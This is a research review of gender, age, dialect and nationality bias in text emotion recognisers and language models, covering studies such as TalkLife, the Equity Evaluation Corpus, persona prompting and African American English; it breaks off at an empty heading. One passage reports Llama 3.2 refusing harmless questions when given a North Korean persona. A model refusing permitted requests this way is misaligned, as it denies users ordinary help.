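A text emotion recogniser can react to gender and age in three ways, even though text has no pitch or accent. First, an author's wording carries some information about both, and probes of text encoders such as DeepMoji can recover part of it. Second, the text may indicate the gender or age of someone it mentions, as in "my daughter feels devastated". Third, a user can give a large language model a persona by telling it to answer as a man, a woman or an older person. A model could treat people equally in one of these respects and not in another, so each needs its own test.

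| Whose gender or age | Test | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The author's | Compare errors on texts by real men and women | The model misreads one group more often, for whatever reason |
| A mentioned person's | Change only the word for that person | The model reacts to the word itself |
| The persona's | Change only the persona in the prompt | The model attributes different emotions to the groups |

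Classifiers make more errors on men's posts than on women's. Changing a mentioned person's gender usually has a small effect, but changing the persona can have a large one. Most of the evidence on age concerns words like "old" and "young" rather than texts by older and younger authors.

### Errors on men's and women's own posts

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel. Users choose a mood tag for each post and can state their gender, so the researchers didn't need outside raters or have to guess gender. They kept 16 of the 64 tags and grouped them into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness) and two sentiments (positive and negative). This left 1,711,514 posts written by 146,883 men and women between 2011 and 2019.

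Earlier research suggested that models often do worse on data from women, perhaps because training sets contain less of it. But it also suggested that women tend to express emotion more openly, which could make their posts easier to classify. Smirnov and colleagues preregistered both hypotheses in a public plan that also fixed the significance thresholds, so they could not adjust the thresholds to suit the results.

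They ran six neural classifiers and three dictionary methods, which look up a text's words in a scored list, and reduced every output to positive, negative or neutral. Suppose a model gets a share c of the posts right, gives a share o the opposite sentiment, and calls a share n neutral. In line with the example in the paper, the error measures are

valence error = o/(o + c), salience error = n/(n + c), total error = o + n

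If each share is one third, the valence and salience errors are both 50% and the total error is 67%. Mistaking anger for fear does not count as an error, since both are negative.

| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Valence error significantly higher for men |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 18 | 18 |
| Emotion | 45 | 43 |
| Mood tag | 144 | 115 |

Women's errors were not significantly higher in any comparison. The difference was larger for salience errors, so classifiers were especially likely to call men's emotional posts neutral, although not every model has a neutral label. Nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters also did worse on men's posts. Smirnov and colleagues did not preregister that part and call it exploratory. To protect users' privacy, they tested only models they could host themselves, which excluded the large commercial ones.

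The counts in the table are somewhat less conclusive than they look. All the models classified the same posts, so anything unusual about the men on TalkLife would affect every row. The significance tests also treat posts as independent, although the average author wrote about 12. Still, with so many authors, the overall direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether men's posts are harder to read

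Smirnov and colleagues suspected that human annotators might misjudge men's texts and pass the errors on through training data. They explored this using enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 short descriptions of events that had made the author feel a particular emotion. The collection's designers removed the emotion word from each description and asked five people to choose the emotion from a list of seven. These readers chose the wrong emotion about 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. With a majority vote for each description, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.047).

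This result fits the researchers' suspicion, but it could also arise because men's descriptions contain fewer clues. In that case, even an ideal reader would make more mistakes about men, so better annotators could not eliminate the gap.

The dictionary methods also made more valence errors on men's posts, even though a word list cannot detect an author's gender. Men must therefore use fewer of the listed words or use them differently. If the neural classifiers make more errors on men's posts for the same reason, removing gender information from their representations would not help, because the gap doesn't depend on detecting gender.

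Li and colleagues tested whether readers recognize an author's emotions better when they resemble the author. For each social media post, they recruited three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. The matched annotators found 39% of the emotions that authors had reported, compared with 35% for the others. The study had too few posts per group to show which of the three traits mattered.

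Li and colleagues also added the author's age, gender and race to the prompts of five language models. The change in F1 scores was statistically significant, but the median stayed at about 0.40. These details seem to supply very little of the information missing from the text.

### How unequal errors create false differences

Researchers often use these classifiers to compare how much emotion two groups express. Suppose the same share f of women's posts and men's posts are sad. If the classifier misses a share e of women's sad posts and e + d of men's, it finds sadness in f(1 − e) of the women's posts and f(1 − e − d) of the men's. Women will then appear sadder than men by

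f(1 − e) / f(1 − e − d) − 1 = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

Smirnov and colleagues call this false difference the bias attribution factor. The share f cancels out, so the factor does not depend on how common sadness is. With e = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the factor is 0.5/0.4 − 1, or 25%, even though sadness is equally common in both groups.

In the TalkLife data, the factor was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and reached 50% for some. Real events can have effects of a similar size. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain, and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

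The average factor was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "angry" (5%), "frustrated" (4%) and "annoyed" (4%). The factor depends on e as well as d. When d is 0.1, the factor is 14% if e is 0.2 and 25% if e is 0.5. An emotion can therefore rank high partly because classifiers often miss it in everyone, so the ranking doesn't directly show which emotions are harder to detect in men.

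The distortion is probably smaller in most real studies, partly because the formula compares a group of women with a group of men, while most groups are mixed. If a share w of a group are women, the classifier finds f(1 − e − (1 − w)d). With the same e and d, increasing the share of women from 40% to 60% would produce a false increase of 0.46/0.44 − 1, or 4.5%.

The formula also leaves out false positives. Suppose 10% of posts are sad, and the classifier also labels 10% of the other posts sad. It then labels 14% of women's posts sad (5% correctly and 9% wrongly) and 13% of men's (4% and 9%), a relative difference of 8% instead of 25%. The difference might shrink further for negative posts overall, since the classifiers mislabelled men's positive posts as negative more often than women's.

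### Classifiers that learn an author's style

A text classifier can also treat authors unequally because its training labels depend on who wrote the text. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, call this implicit bias, since the text need not mention any group. They trained a small neural network on tweets divided equally between positive and negative examples and between two groups of authors. However, 80% of the examples from one group were positive, compared with 20% from the other.

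For gender and age, the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, not to recognize emotion. Sentiment was tested only by race, using the tweets in two dialects from Elazar and Goldberg's study. The results show how the mechanism works.

| Authors | Positive in training | False positive rate | Missed positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Women | 20% | 12.3% | 23.0% |
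| Aged 18–34 | 80% | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| Aged 35 and over | 20% | 9.9% | 26.4% |

The network gave positive answers more often for groups that had more positive training examples. To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the writer's group and estimated how much each word influenced each network. When the training labels were skewed, the two networks relied more on the same words.

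This mechanism cannot by itself explain the TalkLife results. Smirnov and colleagues found more errors on both men's positive posts and their negative ones, whereas a classifier that had learned to associate men's style with unpleasant emotions would make more errors on the positive posts but fewer on the negative ones.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Debiased-TC, adds a layer that weights each word before the classifier processes it. Gradient reversal trains this layer to give more weight to words that help with the task and less to words that reveal the writer's group. The gap in false positive rate between men and women fell from 11.6 to 4.0 percentage points, and the gap between age groups fell from 15.0 to 7.3, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second type of network, accuracy fell by about two points. Adding tweets until the labels were balanced left smaller gaps, of 0.8 and 3.7 points,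 and gave higher accuracy, but it required more data.

Reweighting the examples did not help, although a nearly identical formula worked well in Lin and colleagues' experiments on speech. In one of the sentiment tests, the reweighted network and the ordinarily trained one had the same results to two decimal places on all five measures. The weights may therefore have had no effect in that run, and the failure is weak evidence against reweighting in general.

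### Changing the gender of a person in the text

To test whether a system's output changes with the gender of a person mentioned in the text, a researcher can write pairs of sentences that differ only in that person's gender. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus for this purpose. The corpus contains 8,640 English sentences made from 11 templates. One pair is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad".

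"Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems" tested 219 entries from 50 teams in a competition to score the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The teams had to run their systems on the test sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. The table counts the systems whose scores differed significantly in each direction.

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant difference |
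|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 |

Between 73% and 86% of the systems consistently favoured one gender. The average difference was 0.03 or less, though the largest for a single pair was 0.34. With 1,584 comparisons per system, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

The systems with no significant difference (last column) still responded to gender. Their four emotion scores changed by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as the other systems' scores, but in no consistent direction. Most of these systems also did poorly on the tweets. Inaccuracy can hide a bias, as with the speech models that seemed fair because they were guessing.

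The templates also mix sentences in which the person feels the emotion, such as "this woman feels angry", with sentences in which the person causes it, such as "this woman made me feel angry". Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not separate the two, so a higher anger score for women could reflect an association with feeling anger or with causing it.

Bias was more common for race than for gender, though the differences were smaller. Twenty-eight systems gave higher anger scores to sentences with African American first names, and seven gave higher scores to those with European American names. The differences were typically about 0.01.

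In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six language models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. They made a male and a female version of 1,000 automatically written photograph captions. For each version, the models chose from 26 emotions to describe how the person felt. The researchers then tested whether each model chose each emotion more often for one gender.

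Only four of the 155 tests were significant, none of them for GPT-5 mini. Chance alone would produce about eight at the 5% level. Herbert and colleagues report gender bias in the three models with at least one significant result, but these figures are not good evidence of it.

These results do not rule out a gender difference either, because the chi-square tests treat the male and female captions as unrelated samples although they come in matching pairs. Suppose a model chooses "sadness" for 300 female captions and for 270 of their male counterparts, and never for only the male caption in a pair. A chi-square test would give a p-value of about 0.14. A paired test would use the 30 pairs in which the label changed, all in the same direction, which is almost impossible by chance.

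Herbert and colleagues also tried four remedies on one of the models, Mistral 7B. The table shows how many of the 26 emotions differed significantly between the male and female captions, and the average chi-square statistic, calculated from the published results. A larger statistic means a clearer difference.

| Remedy | Significant differences | Average chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9 |
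| Instruction to disregard gender bias | 1 | 0.7 |
| Two example captions, one per gender, with the same emotions | 5 | 1.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on paired captions | 0 | 0.3 |

The examples seem to have had the opposite of their intended effect. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotion labels. A drop from one significant difference to none means little, but the lower average supports their conclusion that fine-tuning made the model more consistent.

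A model can give consistent answers across genders and still be inaccurate. Herbert and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned only on captions about women might give the same answers for both genders and so appear unbiased, even though it would be applying patterns learned from women to everyone.

### Language models in the role of a man or a woman

Personas have much larger effects. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. The 7,586 situations came from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described events that had made them feel one of seven emotions. The table shows how often the models gave some of the most common answers.

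| Emotion | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |

All five models answered "anger" more often in the role of a man than in the role of a woman, but the size of the difference varied. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" five times as often as a man, while Mistral 7B and GPT-4 showed smaller differences. For the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", Llama 2 7B answered "anger" as a man and "sadness" as a woman. The woman who had described the event had reported anger.

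To see whether such errors were typical, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited Llama 2 13B to the seven emotions in the survey and compared its answers with what men and women had reported. They give the model's recall and its precision (the share of its answers that were right). Recall divided by precision is the number of times the model named an emotion for each time someone reported it.

| Emotion and persona | Recall | Precision | Named per report |
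|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 93% | 51% | 1.8 |
| Anger, woman | 49% | 81% | 0.6 |
| Sadness, man | 88% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Sadness, woman | 98% | 46% | 2.1 |

The model attributed anger to men nearly twice as often as men had reported it, and sadness to women about twice as often as women had reported it. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model's answers reflect stereotypes rather than men's and women's real experiences.

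The comparison shows that the model misjudged these events, but not how often men and women feel anger in daily life, because the survey asked people for an example of each emotion and so spread the reports fairly evenly. The prompts may also have enlarged the effect, since they instructed the models to stay true to the characteristics of the role. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) applies the same method to nationality, alone and combined with gender.

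### Why results for anger point in opposite directions

In the 2018 competition, more systems gave higher anger scores to sentences about women, whereas the language models attributed anger mainly to men. Herbert and colleagues found no clear difference for anger in any model. The three tests measure different things, so these results are less contradictory than they seem.

Most sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus name the emotion, so the system only has to judge its strength. A persona prompt describes an event that could cause several emotions, so gender can affect which one the system chooses, as it did in the earlier example of a raised voice. Captions narrow down the emotion more than persona prompts but less than the corpus sentences, because they describe the scene and the person's actions without naming an emotion.

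This explanation fits one detail of the 2018 results. In sentences without an emotion word, changing the gender tended to change the scores slightly more. But the studies also used different kinds of models from different years, and none ran all three tests on the same model.

Stereotypes are not a sufficient explanation, because they can account for either result and so do not predict which one a new model will produce. Kiritchenko and Mohammad link the higher scores for women to the belief that women are more emotional, while Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues link men's anger to the belief that men are assertive.

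The TalkLife study addresses a different question. A model could attribute anger to men whenever a prompt mentions them and still miss anger in men's posts, because the posts do not state the author's gender.

### Words about age

Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a blogging community of older adults and replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools and report that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to get a positive score.

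The factor of 1.66 is the change in the odds of a positive score relative to a neutral one, and it applies only to tools that rely on word lists and whose developers had not validated them on social media. For similar tools that learn from labelled texts, the statistical model multiplies this factor by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no difference. Tested individually, only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score the "young" sentences positive.

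Some of the swaps also change more than age. "Old age is worth waiting for" makes sense, but "young age is worth waiting for" doesn't. A different score for a sentence like this may not be evidence of bias against older people.

Díaz and colleagues also looked for subtler age associations in word embeddings. For each of 500 common adjectives, they subtracted the vector for "young", added the vector for "old", and looked up the nearest word. For "stubborn" this gave "obstinate", while the reverse calculation gave "courageous". Compared with similar words chosen without reference to age, the "old" versions were 0.91 times as likely to get a positive score and the "young" versions 1.09 times as likely.

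To find the source of the bias, the researchers trained their own classifier on more than a million tweets that a program had labelled by their emoticons. The classifier's predicted probability that a sentence was positive was, on average, 0.067 higher for "young" sentences than for their "old" counterparts. After they removed the 13,781 tweets that mentioned "old" or "young", the difference fell to 0.006.

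This remedy works almost by definition for a classifier that only counts words, since a word absent from its training data cannot affect its output. It may not work for a modern text encoder, which has already learned associations with "old" from other texts. Steed and colleagues found this problem with identity terms in toxic comments.

More recent work on age has mostly tested personas and generated text. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), a persona's age is one of the attributes that shift the emotion intensities language models predict. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) analysed 594 stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 and found that they often portrayed older adults through loss, familiar routines and help from younger people. A model that makes these associations might also be more likely to find sadness in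 a text about an older person, although writing a story is a different task from recognising emotion.

The clearest recent result comes from models that process images. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the emotions 17 such models assign to the same images in the role of a young or an older person. In 746 cases, a model gave an unpleasant emotion only as the older person, and in 239 only as the young one. In the older role, sadness and fear increased most, while surprise and joy became less common.

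The older persona mentioned memories in 32% of its descriptions, compared with 4% for the young one. A persona described only as "retired" produced much the same shift. Leaving a person's age out of a prompt may therefore not prevent the effect if other details suggest how old they are.

None of these age studies compares a recogniser's errors on emotional texts by older and younger authors. Li and colleagues recruited authors aged 18 to 59 but had too few posts to analyse age separately, and Liu and colleagues' age test did not involve emotion. A study like the one on TalkLife, with authors of different ages labelling their own posts, could show whether classifiers also miss more emotion in older people's writing.

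## Dialect, nationality and language in text emotion recognition

An insult can express anger in one community and affection in another, and an event that embarrasses people in one country can leave people elsewhere unmoved. A recogniser that has learned only the majority's interpretations will misclassify other people's texts. Giving it the author's background as input may correct these errors, or may make it predict emotions from stereotypes.

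Text recognisers detect anger too often in African American English, although the size of the problem is uncertain. Language models attribute different emotions to people of different nationalities. Cultural information helps when it explains what something in the text means, but naming only a person's country can make a model less accurate.

### False anger in African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar. In "They be the real troublemakers", for example, "be" marks a habit. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, compared recognisers' errors on this dialect and on General American English, using 2.7 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014.

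The researchers had no record of the authors' race, so they estimated how strongly each tweet showed the dialect. Their software looks for 15 features, such as a missing "is" or "are" ("she a nurse") and "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"). Two of the features involve profanity or slurs: the n-word, and compounds such as "some random-ass bar". The software rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, and the average is the tweet's dialect density:

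density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅) / 15

The researchers counted a density of 0.07 or more as high. A tweet with the maximum score on one feature and zero on the rest would fall just short, at 0.067. As a check, they compared tweets' density with the share of African American residents in the neighbourhood and found a correlation of 0.68.

Annotators then rated 875 tweets, about half of them high in density, for seven emotions. Three of the annotators were African American speakers of the dialect, and nine did not speak it. Only the three speakers' ratings counted for the high-density tweets, but any annotator's ratings could count for the rest.

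SpanEmo, a popular text emotion recogniser, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on General American English and 60% on African American English. GPT-4o mini's rate averaged only 12%, but it was 2.8 times as high on African American English, which implies roughly 6% on General American English and 18% on African American English. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in African American English, in roughly 14% of joyful tweets compared with 4%.

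Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini that its developers trained further on folk tales, oral histories and community publications, did only slightly better. Its false positive rate for anger was still 2.6 times as high on African American English.

### How far the tweets support the result

SpanEmo's gap of 35 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but other features of the design could have made it larger or smaller.

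The labels for African American English depend on three people. They agreed well on anger, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.50 among the other annotators. But three people cannot represent every speaker of a dialect, and 24% of the high-density tweets had a rating from only one of them. Four of the annotators also co-wrote the study.

The number of annotators also affects how often tweets are labeled "angry". Most high-density tweets had two annotators and the rest had one, while the other tweets had 3.4 on average. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of finding an ambiguous tweet strongly angry, and otherwise finds it not angry at all. If one strong vote is enough for the label, 32% of ambiguous high-density tweets get it, compared with 49% of ambiguous tweets with three annotators. If the most common answer wins, the figure for three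 annotators is 10%.

Dorn and colleagues describe both rules. A rule that requires only one strong vote would exaggerate the gap in false positives, because it labels more General American tweets as angry and so counts fewer of the model's answers as mistakes. A rule based on the most common answer would understate the gap.

SpanEmo's threshold was also unusually low. The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold would reduce false positives in both dialects, perhaps by different amounts. The low threshold can't explain the results for GPT-4o mini, which doesn't use one.

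The biggest difficulty is that profanity helps to define high dialect density. High-density tweets therefore contain more profanity by definition, and a recogniser that treated every swear word as anger would make more mistakes on them whatever the dialect. Comparing tweets with equal amounts of profanity would separate the effect of swearing from that of grammar. Slang has also changed since 2014, so the rates may differ for recent posts.

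### When one phrase has two meanings

Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which many white readers take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans. Suppose the phrase appears in 950 training posts in General American English, where 80% of the writers are angry, and in 50 posts in African American English, where 30% are. Overall, 775 of the 1,000 posts are angry, so a model that ignores dialect would estimate a 78% chance of anger for any post with the phrase. That estimate is 48 percentage points too high for the posts in African American English.

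A model that detects the dialect could learn the correct 30%, but only from correct labels. If annotators who don't know the dialect mark 80% of the African American posts as angry too, detecting it doesn't help. With correct labels, demographic leakage helps the model classify the text correctly, and adversarial removal of dialect would prevent this by forcing the model to treat both groups of posts alike.

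Dorn and colleagues fitted a regression for each annotator and each of the four best models to find out which features influenced the ratings. The table gives the average size of the statistically significant effects across all emotions.

| Feature | Speakers of the dialect | Other annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds with "-ass" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

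Profanity affected the models' answers more than the speakers' ratings, as the explanation predicts, but for the n-word the difference is small. The averages are also hard to compare because they leave out effects that were not significant. On anger, disgust and joy, the models agreed more with the other annotators than with the speakers, which is further evidence that the models learned an outsider's reading.

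One result that fits less well is that speakers of the dialect reported more anger than the other annotators did, even in high-density tweets. Disgust was the only emotion the other annotators reported more often. So in this sample, the other annotators did not see too much anger overall, though they may have seen it in the wrong tweets. The models' false positives could come simply from treating certain words as signs of anger.

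The researchers also ran recognisers on the full set of tweets. The recognisers predicted anger more often in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the correlation does not show that the predictions were wrong. A tweet's location is also where the author posted it, which may not be where they live.

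The correlation between predicted anger and the share of white residents was stronger, at −0.51, so differences between white and African American residents may not explain the whole pattern. Los Angeles has other large communities with their own ways of speaking, and Dorn and colleagues suggest studying Chicano English next.

### Giving a model a nationality

Language models change their answers when a prompt assigns them a nationality, much as they do when it assigns a gender. *From Anger to Joy* asked four models to answer as people from 110 countries, 22 in each of five United Nations regions. Every persona responded to the same 7,665 events from ISEAR, the international survey also used in the study of gender personas.

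The models gave "shame" more often for Asia-Pacific countries, "fear" and "joy" for African ones, and "embarrassment" for Western European ones. For instance, Gemma 2 answered "anger" to "a big fight with my parents" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian. The events were the same for each country, so only the country can explain the difference.

Some of the models' explanations generalized about national cultures. Given a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 output "shame" when assigned a Chinese persona, and its explanation cited Confucian values. With an Indian persona, it output "frustration" and described such discussions as common in India.

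It is harder to tell how many of these answers are wrong, because nobody asked people in all 110 countries how they would feel about the events. The survey does include people's own reports from 16 countries. The models usually recognised joy (85% to 98% of the time, depending on the country) and sadness (75% to 95%). They recognised anger and shame less often, with rates for anger ranging from 33% for Sweden to 66% for Malawi, and for shame from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi.

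For China, the models recognised only 34% of the cases in which people had reported shame. A model can therefore associate a region with shame and still miss most real cases if it predicts shame for the wrong events.

The study also combined nationality with gender, but those results need checking because accuracy for fear fell by exactly 0.01 for men and rose by exactly 0.05 for women in all 16 countries. Separate measurements on different people's events would be very unlikely to match so closely.

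Refusal rates also varied by nationality. Llama 3.2 declined to answer 6.0% of the time for Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3.3% to 3.8% for the other regions. With a North Korean persona, it sometimes refused to answer even about harmless events, such as getting into a crowded bus.

### Whether multilingual models carry over English norms

A multilingual model may still interpret emotion in an English way. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested the encoder XLM-RoBERTa for this in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. They translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and measured how far apart each encoder placed them. If two encoders organise emotions the same way, words close together in one should be close together in the other.

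The average correlation between the English and Japanese distances was only 0.06 when each language had its own encoder, but 0.49 within XLM-RoBERTa. The correlation with English also rose from 0.21 to 0.44 for Chinese and from 0.22 to 0.63 for Spanish. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards the English pattern.

Alternatively, encoders trained separately on different text may differ for reasons unrelated to culture. English provides a partial check. It kept its structure better in XLM-RoBERTa, where its pattern correlated at 0.76 with the pattern in the English-only encoder, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the other languages. But the word list was originally in English, and its 271 words became only 210 different ones in Chinese, so translation had already removed some distinctions.

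Psychologists have described Americans as expressing pride more openly and Japanese people as expressing shame more readily. The researchers also tested whether GPT-3 reflects this difference. They compared the probability of phrases such as "I feel proud" in each language after six situations, including an award in front of colleagues, and found no consistent pattern. However, a phrase's probability also depends on its length and on how many other ways the language has to say the same thing, so comparing "proud" with "ashamed" within each language would have been a better test.

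Two volunteers per language rated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 19 questions. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers suited the culture better when the question was in English with "You live in China" or "You live in Japan" added than when it was in the local language.

In one example, GPT-4 answered "nervous and anxious" when asked in English how confronting a friend in the friend's home would feel, and "fun and exciting" when asked in Japanese. The Japanese question used a word that can also mean a contest, so the translation may explain that answer.

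Later studies also found that prompting a model in a language does not reliably make its answers reflect the culture of that language's speakers. Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, compared models' answers about 400 events with those of people in six countries. For Ethiopia, GPT-4 was 54% accurate in English but 29% in Amharic, even though both prompts named the country. When the prompt was in Hindi, adding that the person lived in India raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

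### Results by language

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. For most of the languages, fluent speakers marked every emotion they thought the author of a text might have felt. The Emakhuwa texts were instead translated from the Mozambican Portuguese ones and apparently kept the same labels. For ten of the languages, the table gives the best macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each emotion) among five language models that had seen eight examples.

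| Language | Source of the texts | Annotators per text | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the collection | 4–5 | 79.7 |
| Russian | Social media | 3–10 | 77.0 |
| Latin American Spanish | Social media | 5 | 73.3 |
| English | Social media | 5–30 | 65.6 |
| German | Social media | 7 | 59.2 |
| Hausa | News and social media | 5 | 51.9 |
| Swahili | News and social media | 3 | 33.3 |
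| Yoruba | News | 3 | 27.4 |
| isiZulu | News and social media | 3 | 22.0 |
| Emakhuwa | News and social media | 3 | 20.4 |

English ranks fourth in this table, so how well the models know a language does not alone explain their scores. People wrote the Hindi sentences to express emotion about a given topic, ChatGPT added a few hundred more, and most of the test sentences have only one label. News reports in Yoruba probably express emotion less clearly. The scores are therefore not a valid ranking of how well a model understands speakers of each language.

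Still, the choice of texts is probably not the only reason for the low scores for several African languages. The Hausa texts also come from news and social media, but the Hausa score is more than twice that of isiZulu or Emakhuwa. Muhammad and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of training data. The models also generally did better with instructions in English than in the language of the text. In these languages, a recogniser may fail because it can't process the words well enough for cultural differences to matter.

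All five models date from early 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones also have large gaps between languages. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on everyday scenarios in seven languages, with native speakers choosing among 14 emotions. On the text-only scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 62% accurate in English and 30% in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 58% and 36%.

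The researchers chose difficult cases, keeping only scenarios for which three language models, including these two, had given different answers in different languages. If native speakers everywhere agreed about a scenario, the models must have been wrong in at least one language. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary texts.

### Why ignoring culture also causes errors

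Emotional norms differ between cultures, which is a problem for developers who try to avoid stereotypes by giving the same reading to everyone. In the study by Belay and colleagues, the most common answers in Germany and India matched for 29% of the events. Even in the countries that agreed most, such as Germany and the United Arab Emirates, the most common answers matched for only 55%.

These figures overstate the effect of culture, because the researchers looked for events that would divide the countries. Two groups of five people from the same country would also disagree about some events. But ignoring the differences can lead to mistakes. When asked about not tipping a waiter, GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries, while most respondents in Germany and the United Arab Emirates reported no particular emotion.

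A similar problem appears in the Japanese scenarios in the study by Dai and colleagues, where models chose sadness or embarrassment about 20 percentage points less often than Japanese speakers did.

Cultural knowledge is most useful when it explains something in the text. In East Asia, for example, white lanterns are associated with funerals, and a reader who doesn't know this may mistake a scene of mourning for a peaceful evening. Similarly, a reader who knows African American English is better able to interpret "You're a fool". The author's race or nationality is at most a clue to what the text means.

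Relying only on how people in a country tend to feel is riskier. Suppose 45% of people in country A and 55% in country B would feel guilty about not tipping, and everyone else would feel nothing. A model that isn't given the country can be right only half the time. Given the country, it is most accurate if it predicts "nothing" for everyone in A and "guilt" for everyone in B, which makes it right 55% of the time.

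Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the model has turned a ten-point difference between the countries into a 100-point one. It now labels everyone in B as feeling guilty, including the 45% who do not. Reporting probabilities of 45% and 55% would avoid this, as would asking the person, whose own reaction matters more than the national average.

### Adding demographic details to a prompt

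Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested whether details about a person help models recognise that person's emotions. They tried every combination of seven details with five fairly small models on the ISEAR events. The table gives accuracy in per cent over seven emotions.

| Model | No details | Country | Religion | Father's occupation | Gender | Age | All seven |
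|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.6 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.0 | 42.7 | 46.8 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.3 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 35.7 | 32.5 | 29.6 | 29.9 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.1 |

Naming the country lowered Gemma's accuracy by 25 percentage points and Llama's by 13, but raised Mistral's by 9. Gemma was the most accurate model when given no details, and every combination of details lowered its accuracy. This fits the idea that a country's name can interfere with how a model classifies a text it would otherwise have classified correctly.

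Mistral's improvement is probably not due to knowledge of culture. Every detail helped, and the father's occupation helped more than the country. The prompt without details asked the model to rate the text, while the others asked how a certain kind of person would rate it. Mistral may have improved because the question was about a person.

Age was the most helpful single detail, or the least harmful, for four of the five models. But about 83% of the people in the survey were between 18 and 25, so their ages can't have added much information. Age may have scored well because it changed the models' answers less than the other details did.

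Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude from emotion recognition and four other tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, that one to three well-chosen details work best. Emotion recognition only partly fits this rule, because Llama did best with four or five details and even then gained only about one percentage point over no details. Li and colleagues also found little benefit from adding the writer's age, gender and race to prompts about social media posts.

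Giving models the wrong country would be a more direct test. If the correct country helped more than a wrong one, the model would be using knowledge about that country. If both helped equally, the benefit would come from the wording of the prompt.

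## How bias passes into systems that use emotion outputs

Most organisations that use emotion labels do so to trigger an action, rank people or train another model, so any bias in the label affects the result. Researchers have measured unequal errors in technology for call centres, job interviews and health care, but have mostly predicted the resulting harm rather than measured it. European Union law bans some uses of emotion recognition and regulates others, but it does not limit leakage or error gaps.

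### What the next system receives

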